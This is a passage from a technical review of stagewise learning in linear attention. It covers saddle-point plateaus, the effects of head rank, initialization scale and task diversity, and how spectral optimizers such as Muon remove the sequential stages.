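|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 191 | 75 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 791 | 330 | 220 |

With the smaller initialization, the first product reaches 90 percent of its target at time 53 and the second reaches 10 percent at time 71, so the loss plateaus between those times. With the larger initialization, the second product begins to rise before the first has finished, and the first two drops merge. The last direction is slow enough to leave a plateau in both cases.

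The model has intermediate saddles because each product can rest at either zero or its target. As in the two-weight model, a smaller initialization lengthens the time between successive drops in the loss but does not make the drops longer. This effect of initialization distinguishes the stages from the slow tail of the merged layer with scalar labels.

In Zhang and colleagues' terms, these stages come from the data. If all eigenvalues are equal, every product grows at the same rate, so one that starts twice as large as another leads by a fixed time, about a sixth of the duration of a rise, however small their initial values. This lead is too short to produce a plateau between their rises.

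The stages depend on the shared eigenvectors. If the entries of W are instead independent standard normal, the average of WAWᵀ is tr(A) times the identity for any fixed matrix A. The term that drives the growth of the value matrix has this form, so only a multiple of the identity grows. All directions then share a single number, as they do in the merged layer with scalar labels, and the loss drops once. This calculation from the model's loss shows that vector labels are not enough to produce stages in a merged layer.

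The loss formula of Mainali and Teixeira is also half the sum over eigenvectors derived earlier for the separate layer, with a_d in place of m_d. The two layers therefore have plateaus at the same relative heights if the directions finish one at a time. An observer can't identify the mechanism from these heights alone, but can from the plateaus' durations. Starting all weights ten times smaller makes the separate layer's plateaus about ten times longer, but delays the vector-label layer's first drop by only about 14 units of time.

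### Rank measurements in softmax transformers

Mainali and Teixeira then looked for similar stages in transformers with softmax attention. They measured the effective rank of weight matrices, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. For example, a matrix with four equal nonzero singular values and no others has an effective rank of 4, while a matrix with only one has an effective rank of 1. If a model learns a matrix's directions in order, the effective rank should first fall as one direction comes to dominate and then recover as others grow. They also recomputed the effective rank after removing the directions they assumed had converged first, so that later dips would stand out.

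They applied this to attention-only transformers with one to four layers. In the models with two or more layers, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, most clearly in the product of the key and query matrices. The curves with directions removed had several successive minima. The one-layer model did not acquire in-context learning, and the effective rank of its combined output and value matrices rose steadily.

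These dips fit sequential learning, but they are weak evidence for visits to saddles. The solvable model predicts that order and timing depend on the eigenvalues of the data covariance, and the measurements do not test this for the dips. The tasks also differ, since one layer is enough for in-context regression but failed here.

A further measurement compares the directions in a weight matrix M(t) during training with those in its final state:

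```
distance = min over A of ‖A M(t) − M(∞)‖
```

In the attention-only models, this distance settled before in-context learning appeared or at about the same time. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the test error fell long after the training error, a delay known as grokking, and the distance settled as the test error fell. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that the delay occurs because the network is slow to find the right directions. However, the distance is zero for any invertible M(t), whatever its directions, because A can then equal M(∞) times the inverse of M(t). It is therefore informative only for matrices of reduced rank, such as those of a single head whose keys and queries have fewer dimensions than the tokens.

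## Simulations that vary rank, heads, initialization and data

The rank-one simulation tested only one attention layer design. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared the loss curves with the theory.

### Rank and the shared value weight

When a head has R pairs of keys and queries, all the pairs share one value weight:

```
ŷ_q = Σᵢ vᵢ Σᵣ (βᵀkᵢ,ᵣ)(qᵢ,ᵣᵀx_q) ,      r = 1, …, R
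```

A layer with H heads of rank R therefore differs from a layer with RH rank-one heads only in this sharing. The 2^D functions from the rank-one case are still fixed points, because a higher-rank head is equivalent to a rank-one head when all but one of its pairs stay at zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained layers with eight input dimensions, nine heads and prompts of 31 pairs. The eigenvalues of the token covariance were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and summed to 1. They tried every rank from 1 to 8, with six random starts in the main comparison of ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. With rank one, the loss had eight plateaus. With rank two, it had four clear plateaus, when the layer had learned zero, two, four and six components, and it paused briefly or not at all at the levels in between. With rank four, only the plateaus at zero and four components were clear.

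So the long plateaus occur when the number m of learned components is a multiple of R. (The paper's wording is "m divides R", but its examples show that R divides m.) The table applies this rule and the loss formula for fixed points to the four ranks.

| Rank R | Heads needed | Long plateaus after m components | Loss at these plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0.67, 0.52, 0.42, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.24 |
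| 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0.52, 0.36, 0.27 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 4 | 1, 0.36 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four layers have the same lowest loss, 0.21. If R does not divide D, the last head uses only some of its pairs. For example, a layer of rank three should have long plateaus after zero, three and six components.

The flow equations show why the other plateaus are short:

```
τ dvᵢ/dt   = Σᵣ kᵢ,ᵣᵀ G qᵢ,ᵣ
τ dkᵢ,ᵣ/dt = vᵢ G qᵢ,ᵣ
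τ dqᵢ,ᵣ/dt = vᵢ Gᵀ kᵢ,ᵣ
```

For a head to learn its first eigenvector, its value weight, key and query must all grow from near zero. Once the value weight is large, each remaining key-query pair has only two small factors, so it grows exponentially at a rate of about vλ², and no new value weight has to grow first.

These equations give the size of the effect in the running example, with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, if every relevant weight starts at 0.01. With rank-one heads, about 470τ pass between when the first component reaches 90 percent of its target and when the second reaches 10 percent. If a single head of rank two learns both, this gap is about 6τ, shorter than the 10τ that the first component takes to rise. The second pair has already grown to 0.23 by the start of the gap, because the rising value weight drives both pairs.

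This calculation also suggests a test that Zhang and colleagues did not report. If the weights start at 0.0001 instead, the gap within the rank-two head grows to only about 23τ, while the gap between rank-one heads grows to about 48,600τ. The short plateaus should therefore lengthen with the logarithm of 1/(initial size). A layer of rank D has a loss curve much like the merged layer's, but it still has intermediate saddles, which should become visible if the initial weights are small enough.

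Zhang and colleagues checked the explanation by tracking value weights in a smaller layer with five heads, using the eigenvalues of the running example and ranks of two, three and four. A new value weight rose from near zero only in the drops that followed long plateaus. In the other drops, the layer used a head that was already active.

The individual keys in such a head need not each align with a single eigenvector. Near zero, all the head's pairs grow along e₁ by the same factor because they share v. However, rotating the pairs among themselves leaves the sum of kᵣqᵣᵀ unchanged, so we can always choose combinations in which only one pair has a component along e₁. The matrix KᵀQ of the whole head therefore shows what it has learned better than the separate keys do.

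### Number of heads

In later work on many architectures, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of heads while drawing the initial weights from a fixed distribution. The task had three modes with strengths in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. More heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, but more hidden units had little effect on a two-layer linear network.

They attribute the difference to the rich-get-richer process. With more heads, the largest starting weights lie closer together, so the next head to learn starts less far behind. The value weights alone illustrate this when rank-one heads have to learn four eigenvectors. With four heads, the head with the smallest value weight has to learn the last eigenvector, and that weight typically starts 0.2 standard deviations from zero. With 25 heads, the head with the fourth-largest value weight can learn it, and that weight typically starts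 about 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

How adding heads affects the first plateau depends on how the initialization is scaled. Going from four heads to 25 raises the typical size of the largest value weight from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, which would shorten the first plateau by about a third if the standard deviation stayed fixed. But in the experiments on rank, the variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the number of heads, so the largest value weight shrinks by more than a third and the first plateau should get longer.

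### Initialization scale

Zhang and colleagues measure the size of the initial weights by w_init, which is roughly the combined norm of all the value weights. The keys and the queries each have about the same combined norm. In a layer with four rank-one heads, w_init = 0.02 gives each head a value weight of typical size 0.01.

The simulations used six initialization scales for the merged layer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, and six for the separate layer: 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In both layers, a larger initialization shortened every plateau. The paper describes the loss as decaying exponentially at the largest scale. At intermediate scales, the loss curves combined features of the exponential and the sigmoid.

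The two ranges reflect how differently the layers respond. By the plateau formulas, reducing w_init from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶ makes the merged layer's plateau six times longer. The same change would make the separate layer's first plateau 100,000 times longer, which is impractical to simulate. Even the range from 0.8 to 0.02 stretches it greatly. For a head already aligned with e₁ in the running example, the scalar equation gives these times to reach a tenth of the target:

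| Scale w_init | Typical value weight | Time to reach a tenth of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 615τ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 53τ |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 6τ |

The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 10τ in each case. At the largest scale, the wait before the rise is shorter than that, so the plateau disappears.

Exponential decay, which Zhang and colleagues call a hallmark of lazy learning, is weak evidence of laziness here. In a truly lazy run the weights would barely move, but a value weight of 0.4 has to more than triple to reach its final size of 1.31 along e₁, and it has to grow almost fivefold to learn e₄. In the merged layer at w_init = 0.1, the norm of the value weights has to grow more than twentyfold.

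The later experiments separate the size of the starting weights from their structure. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss first fell exponentially, without an initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and sigmoid-shaped drops. When the initial rank matched the rank the task required, the loss fell exponentially throughout training, even though the network ended with the low-rank weights typical of rich training.

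A large initialization can still produce stagewise learning if it lies near one of the invariant manifolds that connect the saddles. In an attention layer, such an initialization would have one or two large heads and the others near zero. Large random weights of equal typical size almost never lie near such a manifold, so scaling up an ordinary initialization removes the stages.

### Repeated eigenvalues

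Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with two pairs of equal eigenvalues (0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15), keeping the other settings of the rank-one simulation. Only some random starts produced a plateau within a pair.

The loss levels remain predictable because any unit vector in the plane of the two leading eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and learning it lowers the loss by the same amount. For prompts of 31 pairs, the formula gives losses of 1, 0.69, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.14 after the model has learned zero to four components.

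Two heads that point in perpendicular directions within the leading plane do not compete, and whether a plateau appears between their drops depends on how far apart their value weights start. If the weights start at 0.010 and 0.008, the drops come at 816τ and 1,020τ by the plateau formula. Each rise lasts about 12τ, so a clear plateau separates the drops. If the second weight starts at 0.0099 instead, its drop comes only 8τ after the first and the two merge.

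If a single head has a high enough rank to learn two directions with equal eigenvalues, the theory predicts no long plateau between them. In a head of rank two, the shared value weight drives both directions at the same rate. One can lead the other because of its starting weights, but a smaller initialization doesn't lengthen the lead.

The later paper varied the spread of the mode strengths more gradually, by making the nth mode's strength proportional to a power of 1/n. Reducing the exponent, which makes the strengths more equal, shortened the plateaus of both linear attention and linear networks.

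### Prompts of varying length

Practical language models predict every token from the tokens before it, so each training sequence supplies contexts of many lengths. Zhang and colleagues imitated this with a next-token loss, which averages the squared error over the labels that follow the first one:

```
L = E (1/N_max) Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² ,      n = 2, …, N_max + 1
```

The prediction ŷₙ uses only the earlier pairs and the input xₙ. With N_max = 31, the number of pairs in the context is uniformly distributed over the integers from 1 to 31.

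The context length N affects the gradient flow only through the mean of 1/N, which replaces 1/N in the earlier formulas. For example, if half of the prompts have 20 pairs and half have 60, the layer trains as if every prompt had 30 pairs, although the average length is 40.

In the simulations, the loss still dropped once with the merged layer and several times with the separate layer. In the theory, the mean of 1/N, where N is the context length, changes the loss levels but has almost no effect on how long the plateaus last, because the growth of small weights depends on Λ², which does not involve N.

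### Higher dimensions

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate layers on the 32- and 64-dimensional data they used for the merged layer. These layers had eight heads, with rank four in 32 dimensions and rank eight in 64. Their loss curves were also noisier than those from small layers, but otherwise similar.

These curves mostly test the early stages, because the last drop in loss is so small and late that it is hard to distinguish from noise. In 32 dimensions, the rank rule gives eight long plateaus, and the first head to grow learns four components. By the loss formula, learning these four lowers the loss by 0.48, whereas learning the last four lowers it by only 0.016. If the heads started each plateau at equal size, the last plateau would be 29² = 841 times as long as the first, because λ₂₉ is 1/29 of λ₁.

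Each comparison changes one setting and keeps the rest fixed, so it is good evidence that rank or initialization size affects the stages in these small layers. The evidence for why is weaker, because a flat stretch of loss may be a saddle or just slow learning of a weak direction, and Zhang and colleagues judge plateaus by eye. Agreement with the predicted loss levels, the growth of new value weights and the response to a smaller initialization help to tell the two apart. A few random initializations can't prove that training converges to the full sequence of saddles as the initial weights approach zero. The runs are also limited to normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels.

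### A comparison without stages

In one published comparison, separating key and query made little difference to training. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (Li, Bai and Huang, 2025) models linear attention as a spin glass, a physical system of many magnetic units with random couplings that pull them in conflicting directions. The attention weights correspond to the units, and the training prompts determine the couplings.

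In an appendix, they trained one head with merged weights and one with separate weights on 20-dimensional inputs and prompts of 100 pairs. The training set had either 120 or 720 prompts, each with its own task vector. With 120 prompts, the two heads trained similarly, but the one with separate weights reached a lower test error. With 720, they performed almost equally well, and the head with separate weights converged slightly faster on test tasks. The main text nevertheless describes their learning dynamics as different, without mentioning stages.

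The merged layer had no plateau because Li and colleagues fix the value matrix at the identity, which removes the layer's saddle at zero. In Bai and Huang's simulations, the same merged model begins learning at once even when its weights start at exactly zero.

The version with separate key and query matrices has a saddle at zero because the two matrices multiply each other. But the inputs have equal variance in every direction. With one full-rank head and a fixed value matrix, small weights therefore grow exponentially at the same rate in all directions, and the model learns them without long gaps in between. Competition between heads could produce stages even with equal eigenvalues, but this model has only one head.

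Even the initial plateau requires small initial weights. A remark in the paper suggests that the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the comparison initialized both factors this way, the entries of their product would start with a typical size of about 4.6, compared with correct values of 0 and 1, and training would begin far from the saddle.

The better generalization with 120 prompts is a separate finding, which the paper does not explain. A preference for low-rank solutions does not obviously explain it, because the correct matrix is the identity, which has full rank. The two versions may instead differ in how they treat directions without training data. The merged head has 420 weights that affect its prediction, so 120 prompts leave at least 300 directions in which it keeps its starting values. With separate key and query weights, their product can change along those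 directions too. Testing whether this accounts for the lower error would require different starting weights.

A small change to the experiment should reveal a contrast in stages even with the value weight fixed. The changed experiment would use one full-rank head with a value weight of 1, the eigenvalues of the running example, prompts of 31 pairs, and a key and query that start at 0.01 along each eigenvector. The flow equations for separate weights put the four components' halfway points at about 31τ, 57τ, 133τ and 560τ. If all four eigenvalues were 0.25, every component would reach its halfway point at about 84τ, and the loss would fall in a single drop. The merged version would start learning immediately in both cases.

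## When the structure lies in the tasks

In the cases so far, the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, while the task vectors had no preferred direction. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, where the inputs have equal variance in every direction and the task vectors come from a few overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. A single attention head then learns the directions that the tasks share first, and the rest later. The paper uses this result to explain why training on several tasks at once can shorten the initial plateau.

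One formula covers both cases. Let C be the covariance matrix of the task vectors, which was the identity until now. Since β = Λ̂w, the matrix that drives the growth of small weights is

```
E( β y_q x_qᵀ ) = Λ C Λ
```

This is Λ² when C = I, and it is C when Λ = I. Doubling an input variance therefore quadruples the signal in that direction, while doubling a task variance only doubles it.

### The reduced equations

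Kwon and colleagues train one head with full-rank key and query matrices. Both start at α times the identity, where α is small. The value weight starts at α√q, where q is the number of directions in which the task vectors vary. The prompts are infinitely long, so Λ̂ equals the identity in each.

The identity matrix is diagonal in any orthonormal basis, including the eigenvectors of C. In that basis the gradient is diagonal too, so the key and query matrices stay diagonal and equal to each other. Let sᵢ be the variance of the task vectors along eigenvector i, and let aᵢ be the matching diagonal entry of both matrices. The layer's coefficient for that direction is vaᵢ², and the correct value is 1. The loss and the gradient flow are

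```
L = Σᵢ sᵢ (1 − v aᵢ²)²

τ daᵢ/dt = sᵢ v aᵢ (1 − v aᵢ²)
τ dv/dt  = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢ² (1 − v aᵢ²)
```

(When they apply these equations to a mixture, Kwon and colleagues print vaᵢ instead of aᵢ² in the last line, which contradicts their general version.)

The directions affect one another only through v. The flow conserves v² − Σᵢ aᵢ², where the sum runs over the q task directions. This quantity starts at zero, so v² = Σᵢ aᵢ² throughout training.

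### Two tasks that share four directions

In Kwon and colleagues' main example, the inputs have 15 dimensions and the task vectors use 12 of them. Each of two tasks has an eight-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces share four directions. A prompt draws its task vector from either subspace with equal probability. Each task has a total variance of 1, so its variance is 1/8 along each of its directions. In the mixture, the four shared directions keep a variance of 1/8 because both tasks use them. The other eight have a variance of 1/16 because only half of the prompts use each one. The comparison case is a single normal distribution with variance 1/12 along each of the 12 directions.

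While the weights are small, a shared direction grows at the rate v/8 and any other direction at v/16. So when the shared entries have grown a hundredfold, the others have grown tenfold. Integrating the equations for α = 0.001 gives approximately these times, in units of τ:

| Directions | 10% of target | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, four shared | 2,918 | 2,924 | 2,928 |
| Mixture, other eight | 2,946 | 2,955 | 2,962 |
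| Single distribution, all twelve | 3,453 | 3,460 | 3,464 |

The loss falls from 1 to 0.5 as the layer learns the shared directions, stays there for about 18τ, and then falls to zero. On a plot of the whole run, the two drops would look like a single drop.

The second stage is short because the value weight v has already grown. Kwon and colleagues describe the remaining directions as having a "warm start", but their key and query entries are still only around 0.03 to 0.04 when the shared directions have been learned, and the layer applies well under one percent of the correct coefficient. By then v is about 4^(1/3) = 1.59 instead of 0.0035, so the remaining entries grow exponentially at a rate of about 0.1 per unit of time, and v rises further as they grow. The same mechanism shortens some plateaus in heads of higher rank.

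Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the first plateau much more than the gap between the two stages. With α = 0.0001, the first plateau would last about 29,000τ, ten times as long as before, while the second group would follow about 42τ after the first, up from 31τ.

### The general result for two tasks

If n of the q directions are shared, the time to leave the initial plateau is, to leading order,

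```
single distribution:   τ √q / α
mixture:               τ (q + n) / ( α (√q + √n) )

ratio = (1 + n/q) / (1 + √(n/q))
```

The ratio is below 1 whenever some but not all directions are shared. In the example it is 0.845. Its lowest value is 0.828, a saving of 17 percent, when about 17 percent of the directions are shared. If the two subspaces have nothing in common, all directions have the same variance and there is no saving. (The main text of the paper defines the overlap ratio with a different denominator, which would give 1/2 instead of 1/3 in the example. The appendix has the right one.)

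The derivation assumes gradient flow on the average loss, infinitely long prompts, two tasks of equal rank and total variance 1, and no variance outside the subspaces. Kwon and colleagues also adopt an ansatz that the weaker entries equal √(α × stronger entry) until the layer has learned the shared directions, and that the coefficient of the shared directions is proportional to the cube of their entries. The first relation follows from the growth rates while the weights are small, which they are for nearly all of the plateau. The leading-order ratio is therefore better justified than the formulas for the end of each stage.

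For the second stage, they derive only upper and lower bounds. In the example, these are about 68τ and 28τ if the layer has to come within 0.001 of the target. They report that the lower bound predicts the total time well, but the bounds differ by only about 40τ, which is hard to see in a total of almost 3,000τ.

### What the saving depends on

The flow equations depend on the task distribution only through C, so a single normal distribution with variances 1/8 and 1/16 would train the layer exactly as the mixture does. The saving therefore comes from the unequal variances, and mixing tasks is one way to produce them.

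The result also depends on holding the total variance fixed, which is a reasonable choice because it makes both losses start at 1. If each task instead had variance 1 along each of its directions, the mixture would have variance 1 along the shared directions and 1/2 along the others, while the single distribution would have variance 1 along all of them. The same equations then give plateaus of 366τ for the mixture and 289τ for the single distribution, so the mixture would be slower.

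The shared value weight matters just as much. If each direction had its own rank-one head, starting at 0.001 and aligned with that direction, the scalar equation from the earlier sections would give a wait of τ/(0.001 sᵢ). A model trained on the single distribution would finish learning at about 12,000τ. A model trained on the mixture would learn the shared directions at 8,000τ and the others only at 16,000τ. Kwon and colleagues do not test this case, but the calculation suggests that unequal task variances can delay the end of training when heads have low rank.

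### Experiments on linear attention and GPT-2

Kwon and colleagues looked for the two stages in a trained layer, using the 12-direction example with 6,000 training prompts. The test error fell first on task vectors from the shared subspace and soon afterwards on task vectors from the remaining directions. The training loss also fell earlier with the mixture than with the single distribution.

These runs support the predicted order of learning better than the predicted times. With the reported learning rate of 0.0025 and α = 0.001, the formula gives a plateau of more than a million gradient descent steps, but the whole run took 2,500. An adaptive optimizer could account for the difference.

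They also trained a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, which uses softmax attention, and four heads per layer. The mixture again shortened the plateau. In a second experiment, half of the prompts used ordinary ten-dimensional task vectors, and the other half used sparse ones with five components set to zero. The two tasks shared the remaining five directions. The overall loss left its plateau when the model learned the sparse task, and the error on the full task dropped shortly after.

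### Earlier evidence that mixed training shortens the plateau

The saving observed in the experiments behind this theory was larger than 17 percent. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on up to six kinds of task. Four were regression problems and two were sparse parity problems, in which the label is the product of two or three hidden coordinates of an input made of +1s and −1s. The table gives the average number of training steps before the model left the plateau on three of the tasks.

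| Kinds of task trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size was the same in every run, so with six tasks only a sixth of the prompts were linear regression. The model left the plateau after seeing about a hundredth as many linear regression prompts as it needed when trained on them alone. Mixing tasks also shortened plateaus in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that process sequences without standard attention. However, adding other tasks did not help a model learn Regbench, a task built from randomly generated automata, although adding Regbench did help it learn the others.

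Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share some structure, that models spend the plateau learning it, and that it is easier to learn when several tasks contain it. To test this, they took models that were just leaving the plateau on one task and trained them on another. The second plateau was shorter. They could not identify the shared structure, but it is not just an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Training first on a retrieval task that requires this circuit did not significantly shorten the later plateaus.

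The size of the value weight is one candidate for what carries over between tasks. In the linear model, a value weight that has grown on one task would speed up learning on a second, even if the two tasks had no directions in common.

But the model does not reproduce the main comparison in these experiments. Kim and colleagues compare a mixture with each task trained alone, whereas the comparison in the theory is with one distribution spread over all the directions. With the same starting weights, the reduced equations give a plateau of about 2,630τ for one of the rank-eight tasks alone, shorter than the mixture's 2,930τ. The single task also has the shorter plateau for any partial overlap. Kwon and colleagues present their result as confirming the hypothesis in their mathematical setting. It shows that shared directions are learned first and the others follow quickly, but it does not explain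 why a transformer learns linear regression sooner when most of its prompts contain something else.

The 17 percent limit applies only when there are two tasks. If six rank-eight tasks share four directions, the growth equations give a plateau about half as long as the one for a single distribution over all 28 directions. This reduction is still far from those in the table.

### Tasks inside and outside the training span

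After training on long prompts, the layer's matrix M is the identity on the span of the training subspaces and zero outside it. The prediction is linear in the task vector, so a layer that is correct for two task vectors is also correct for their sum, even if no training prompt used that sum. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error falls to the label noise for every task in the span as training and test prompts grow long. They test on subspaces between two orthogonal training subspaces, where training tasks have probability zero. With noiseless labels, two rank-five tasks and prompts of 150 pairs, their formula gives an error of about 7 percent of the label variance at every angle between the training subspaces.

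The layer fails outside the span. If the test subspace is tilted out of the span by an angle θ, a fraction sin²θ of the label variance (a quarter at 30 degrees) remains as error, however long the prompt is. The GPT-2 model followed the same pattern in tests, although its predictions need not be linear in the task vector.

### When some prompts repeat one fixed task

All of these task distributions are symmetric around zero, so knowing the average task does not help. Zhang and colleagues removed this symmetry by giving a fixed task vector w₀ to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training prompts and drawing the task vectors for the rest from the standard normal distribution. They used the merged layer with eight heads, four input dimensions and equal input variances. One test set contained only new tasks, which require learning from the prompt, and the other contained only the fixed task,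 which the layer can solve by storing w₀ in its weights (in-weight learning).

Memorization was visible from the first drop in the loss. Immediately after that drop, the training loss and the error on the fixed task were lower when the share of fixed tasks was larger.

The best linear rule that ignores the examples gives an idea of how much memorization can contribute. If a share p of the prompts uses w₀, this rule predicts p w₀ᵀx_q. When w₀ has the typical squared length D and the input variances add up to 1, its error is 1 − p² on the training distribution, (1 − p)² on the fixed task and 1 + p² on new tasks. Memorization therefore lowers the training loss only to 0.96 when p = 0.2, but to 0.36 when p = 0.8. The trained layer can do better than this rule by also using the examples.

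The prediction does not reduce to the short formula here, because that reduction relied on w and −w being equally likely. More precisely, the blocks cᵢ and gᵢ stay at zero only if the mean and the third moments of w are zero. With a fixed task, the gradient for cᵢ near zero is about pΛUᵢΛw₀, so cᵢ begins to grow while the other weights are still small. This fits with memorization appearing at the first drop. The main term that cᵢ adds to the prediction does not contain the labels, so the layer can apply a stored rule to any query. Zhang and colleagues leave the dynamics of the full four-term model to future work.

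Kim and colleagues saw a related order in transformers when the task vectors had a nonzero mean μ. The model learned the average task before it learned to infer individual ones. During the plateau, its predictions closely matched μᵀx, the best answer that ignores the specific task in the prompt.

A finite training set also breaks the symmetry slightly, since a sample of task vectors rarely averages to exactly zero. The extra features in Bai and Huang's finite-prompt model belong to the block gᵢ, which is zero in the ideal solution for long prompts.

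## How the optimizer changes the stages

The saddles are a property of the loss, so they exist whichever optimizer trains the layer, but how long training stays near them depends on the update rule. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because its steps are proportional to the gradient, which is small there. Muon, an optimizer used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, rescales the gradient so that small components produce steps as large as big ones. Dragutinović and colleagues show that a simplified version of Muon trains all the heads of the attention layer at the same time, without plateaus between them.

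### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Let Σⱼ sⱼaⱼbⱼᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the gradient of a weight matrix W, with singular values sⱼ > 0 and unit vectors aⱼ and bⱼ. With learning rate η, the two methods take these steps:

```
gradient descent:            W → W − η Σⱼ sⱼ aⱼ bⱼᵀ
spectral gradient descent:   W → W − η Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼᵀ
```

Spectral gradient descent sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to one. If a gradient has singular values 0.16 and 0.01, gradient descent moves 16 times as far along the first singular direction as along the second, while the spectral method moves equally far along both. Muon does the same to a running average of recent gradients, using a fast approximation instead of the exact singular value decomposition. The theory covers the spectral method, but most of the experiments use Muon.

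Neither method moves if it starts exactly at a saddle, but near one the spectral method scales the small gradient up to full size.

### The theorem for linear attention

Dragutinović and colleagues stack the keys of all heads into one matrix and the queries into another, and put the value weights on the diagonal of a third. They apply the spectral method to these three matrices in the limit of small steps. As in their analysis of gradient flow, they assume that there are as many heads as input dimensions and that each head starts small, balanced and aligned with its own eigenvector. The matrices are then jointly diagonalizable, so the eigenvectors never mix.

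Under gradient flow, the value weight of head d grows at the rate λ_d²v²(1 − κ_dλ_dv³). The spectral method keeps only the sign of this expression, so every head grows at rate one until it reaches its target:

```
v_d(t) = min( t, (λ_d κ_d)^(−1/3) )

M(t) = Σ_d min( t³, 1/(λ_d κ_d) ) e_d e_dᵀ
```

For long prompts, κ_d is close to 1, so the layer learns the component with eigenvalue λ in time proportional to λ^(−1/3). The table compares this with the plateau formula for gradient flow from equal small initial values. The two methods have different units of time, so only ratios of learning times are comparable.

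| Eigenvalue | Time, spectral method | Ratio to the first | Ratio under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 1.71 | 1.26 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 1.59 | 16 |

When the first head reaches its target, the other three are already at 75, 50 and 25 percent of theirs. The loss is then 0.125, whereas under gradient flow it would be on a plateau at 0.6. The loss curve still starts flat because M grows like t³, but smaller starting weights do not make the flat part longer.

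The spectral method still finishes learning the strongest direction first, but only because that direction has the smallest target, 1/λ. In a two-layer linear network, each mode's target is its strength, so the method finishes learning the weakest mode first.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The alignment assumption matters more here than it did for gradient flow. Gradient flow aligns small random keys with the leading eigenvector, but the spectral method favors no direction, so a key that starts with components along several eigenvectors keeps them. Dragutinović and colleagues did not prove the unaligned case, but in simulations from small random weights the heads still grew together. With 20 heads and two input dimensions, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while the spectral method activated all of them.

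The result also depends on how one groups the weights, because the spectral method works on whole matrices. Stacking the keys of all heads into one matrix changes the spectral method but not gradient flow. A simulation with the full key, query and value matrices again showed simultaneous learning.

With finite steps, the spectral method overshoots when a component is almost learned, because even a tiny remaining gradient produces a full-size step. The weight then jumps back and forth across its target. Dragutinović and colleagues saw these oscillations in linear networks, and adding momentum did not remove them.

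Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, avoid the problem by shrinking the learning rate geometrically. They study a merged layer with a fixed value weight, which has no saddle at zero, and use the same inputs in every prompt. Gradient flow still learns weak directions slowly in this model, because the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays at a rate proportional to λ³. The rates for eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.1 therefore differ by a factor of 64. Under the spectral method, every coefficient grows toward 1/λ at the same speed, so the times needed to learn these two directions differ only by a factor of four.

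Ma and colleagues prove that the number of steps does not depend on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, although they have to use the smallest one to set the learning rate. Equalizing the speeds therefore helps even where there are no saddles.

### Noise from small batches

These theorems use the exact gradient. In practice, each step uses a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) argues that the noise in this estimate can make learning sequential again. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign of their sum is nearly random, with a slight bias proportional to the gradient, so the average update over many steps is again proportional to the gradient.

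They work this out for two-layer linear networks. Let θ be the learned strength of a mode and s its target. After rescaling time in the noisy case, the equations are

```
exact gradient:   dθ/dt = √θ sign(s − θ)
strong noise:     dθ/dt = √θ (s − θ)
```

When the weights start near zero and the optimizer uses the exact gradient, a mode of strength s finishes learning at time 2√s, so the weakest mode finishes first. When the gradient is very noisy, a mode reaches half its target at a time of about 1.76/√s, so the strongest mode gets there first.

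The noise restores the order in which modes are learned, but not the long delays between them. The factor √θ lets a mode leave zero in a finite time, however small its initial value. For modes of strength 1 and 0.5, the halfway times differ only by a factor of 1.4. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their equations don't reproduce the pronounced delays in their small-batch simulations, and suggest that real batch noise has a low-rank structure that their model omits. Greater depth separates the modes more clearly.

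They have no theorem for attention. Adding the same kind of noise to the matrix G in the aligned attention layer makes v grow at a rate proportional to λ²(1 − λv³) for long prompts. When the first head reaches 90 percent of its target, the second is at about 38 percent, so the drops in loss would overlap.

### Whether the order affects what a model learns

On the regression task, both methods lead to the same best matrix M, so the order of learning matters only if training stops early. To test whether the order can change the final solution, Dragutinović and colleagues needed tasks where several solutions fit the training data.

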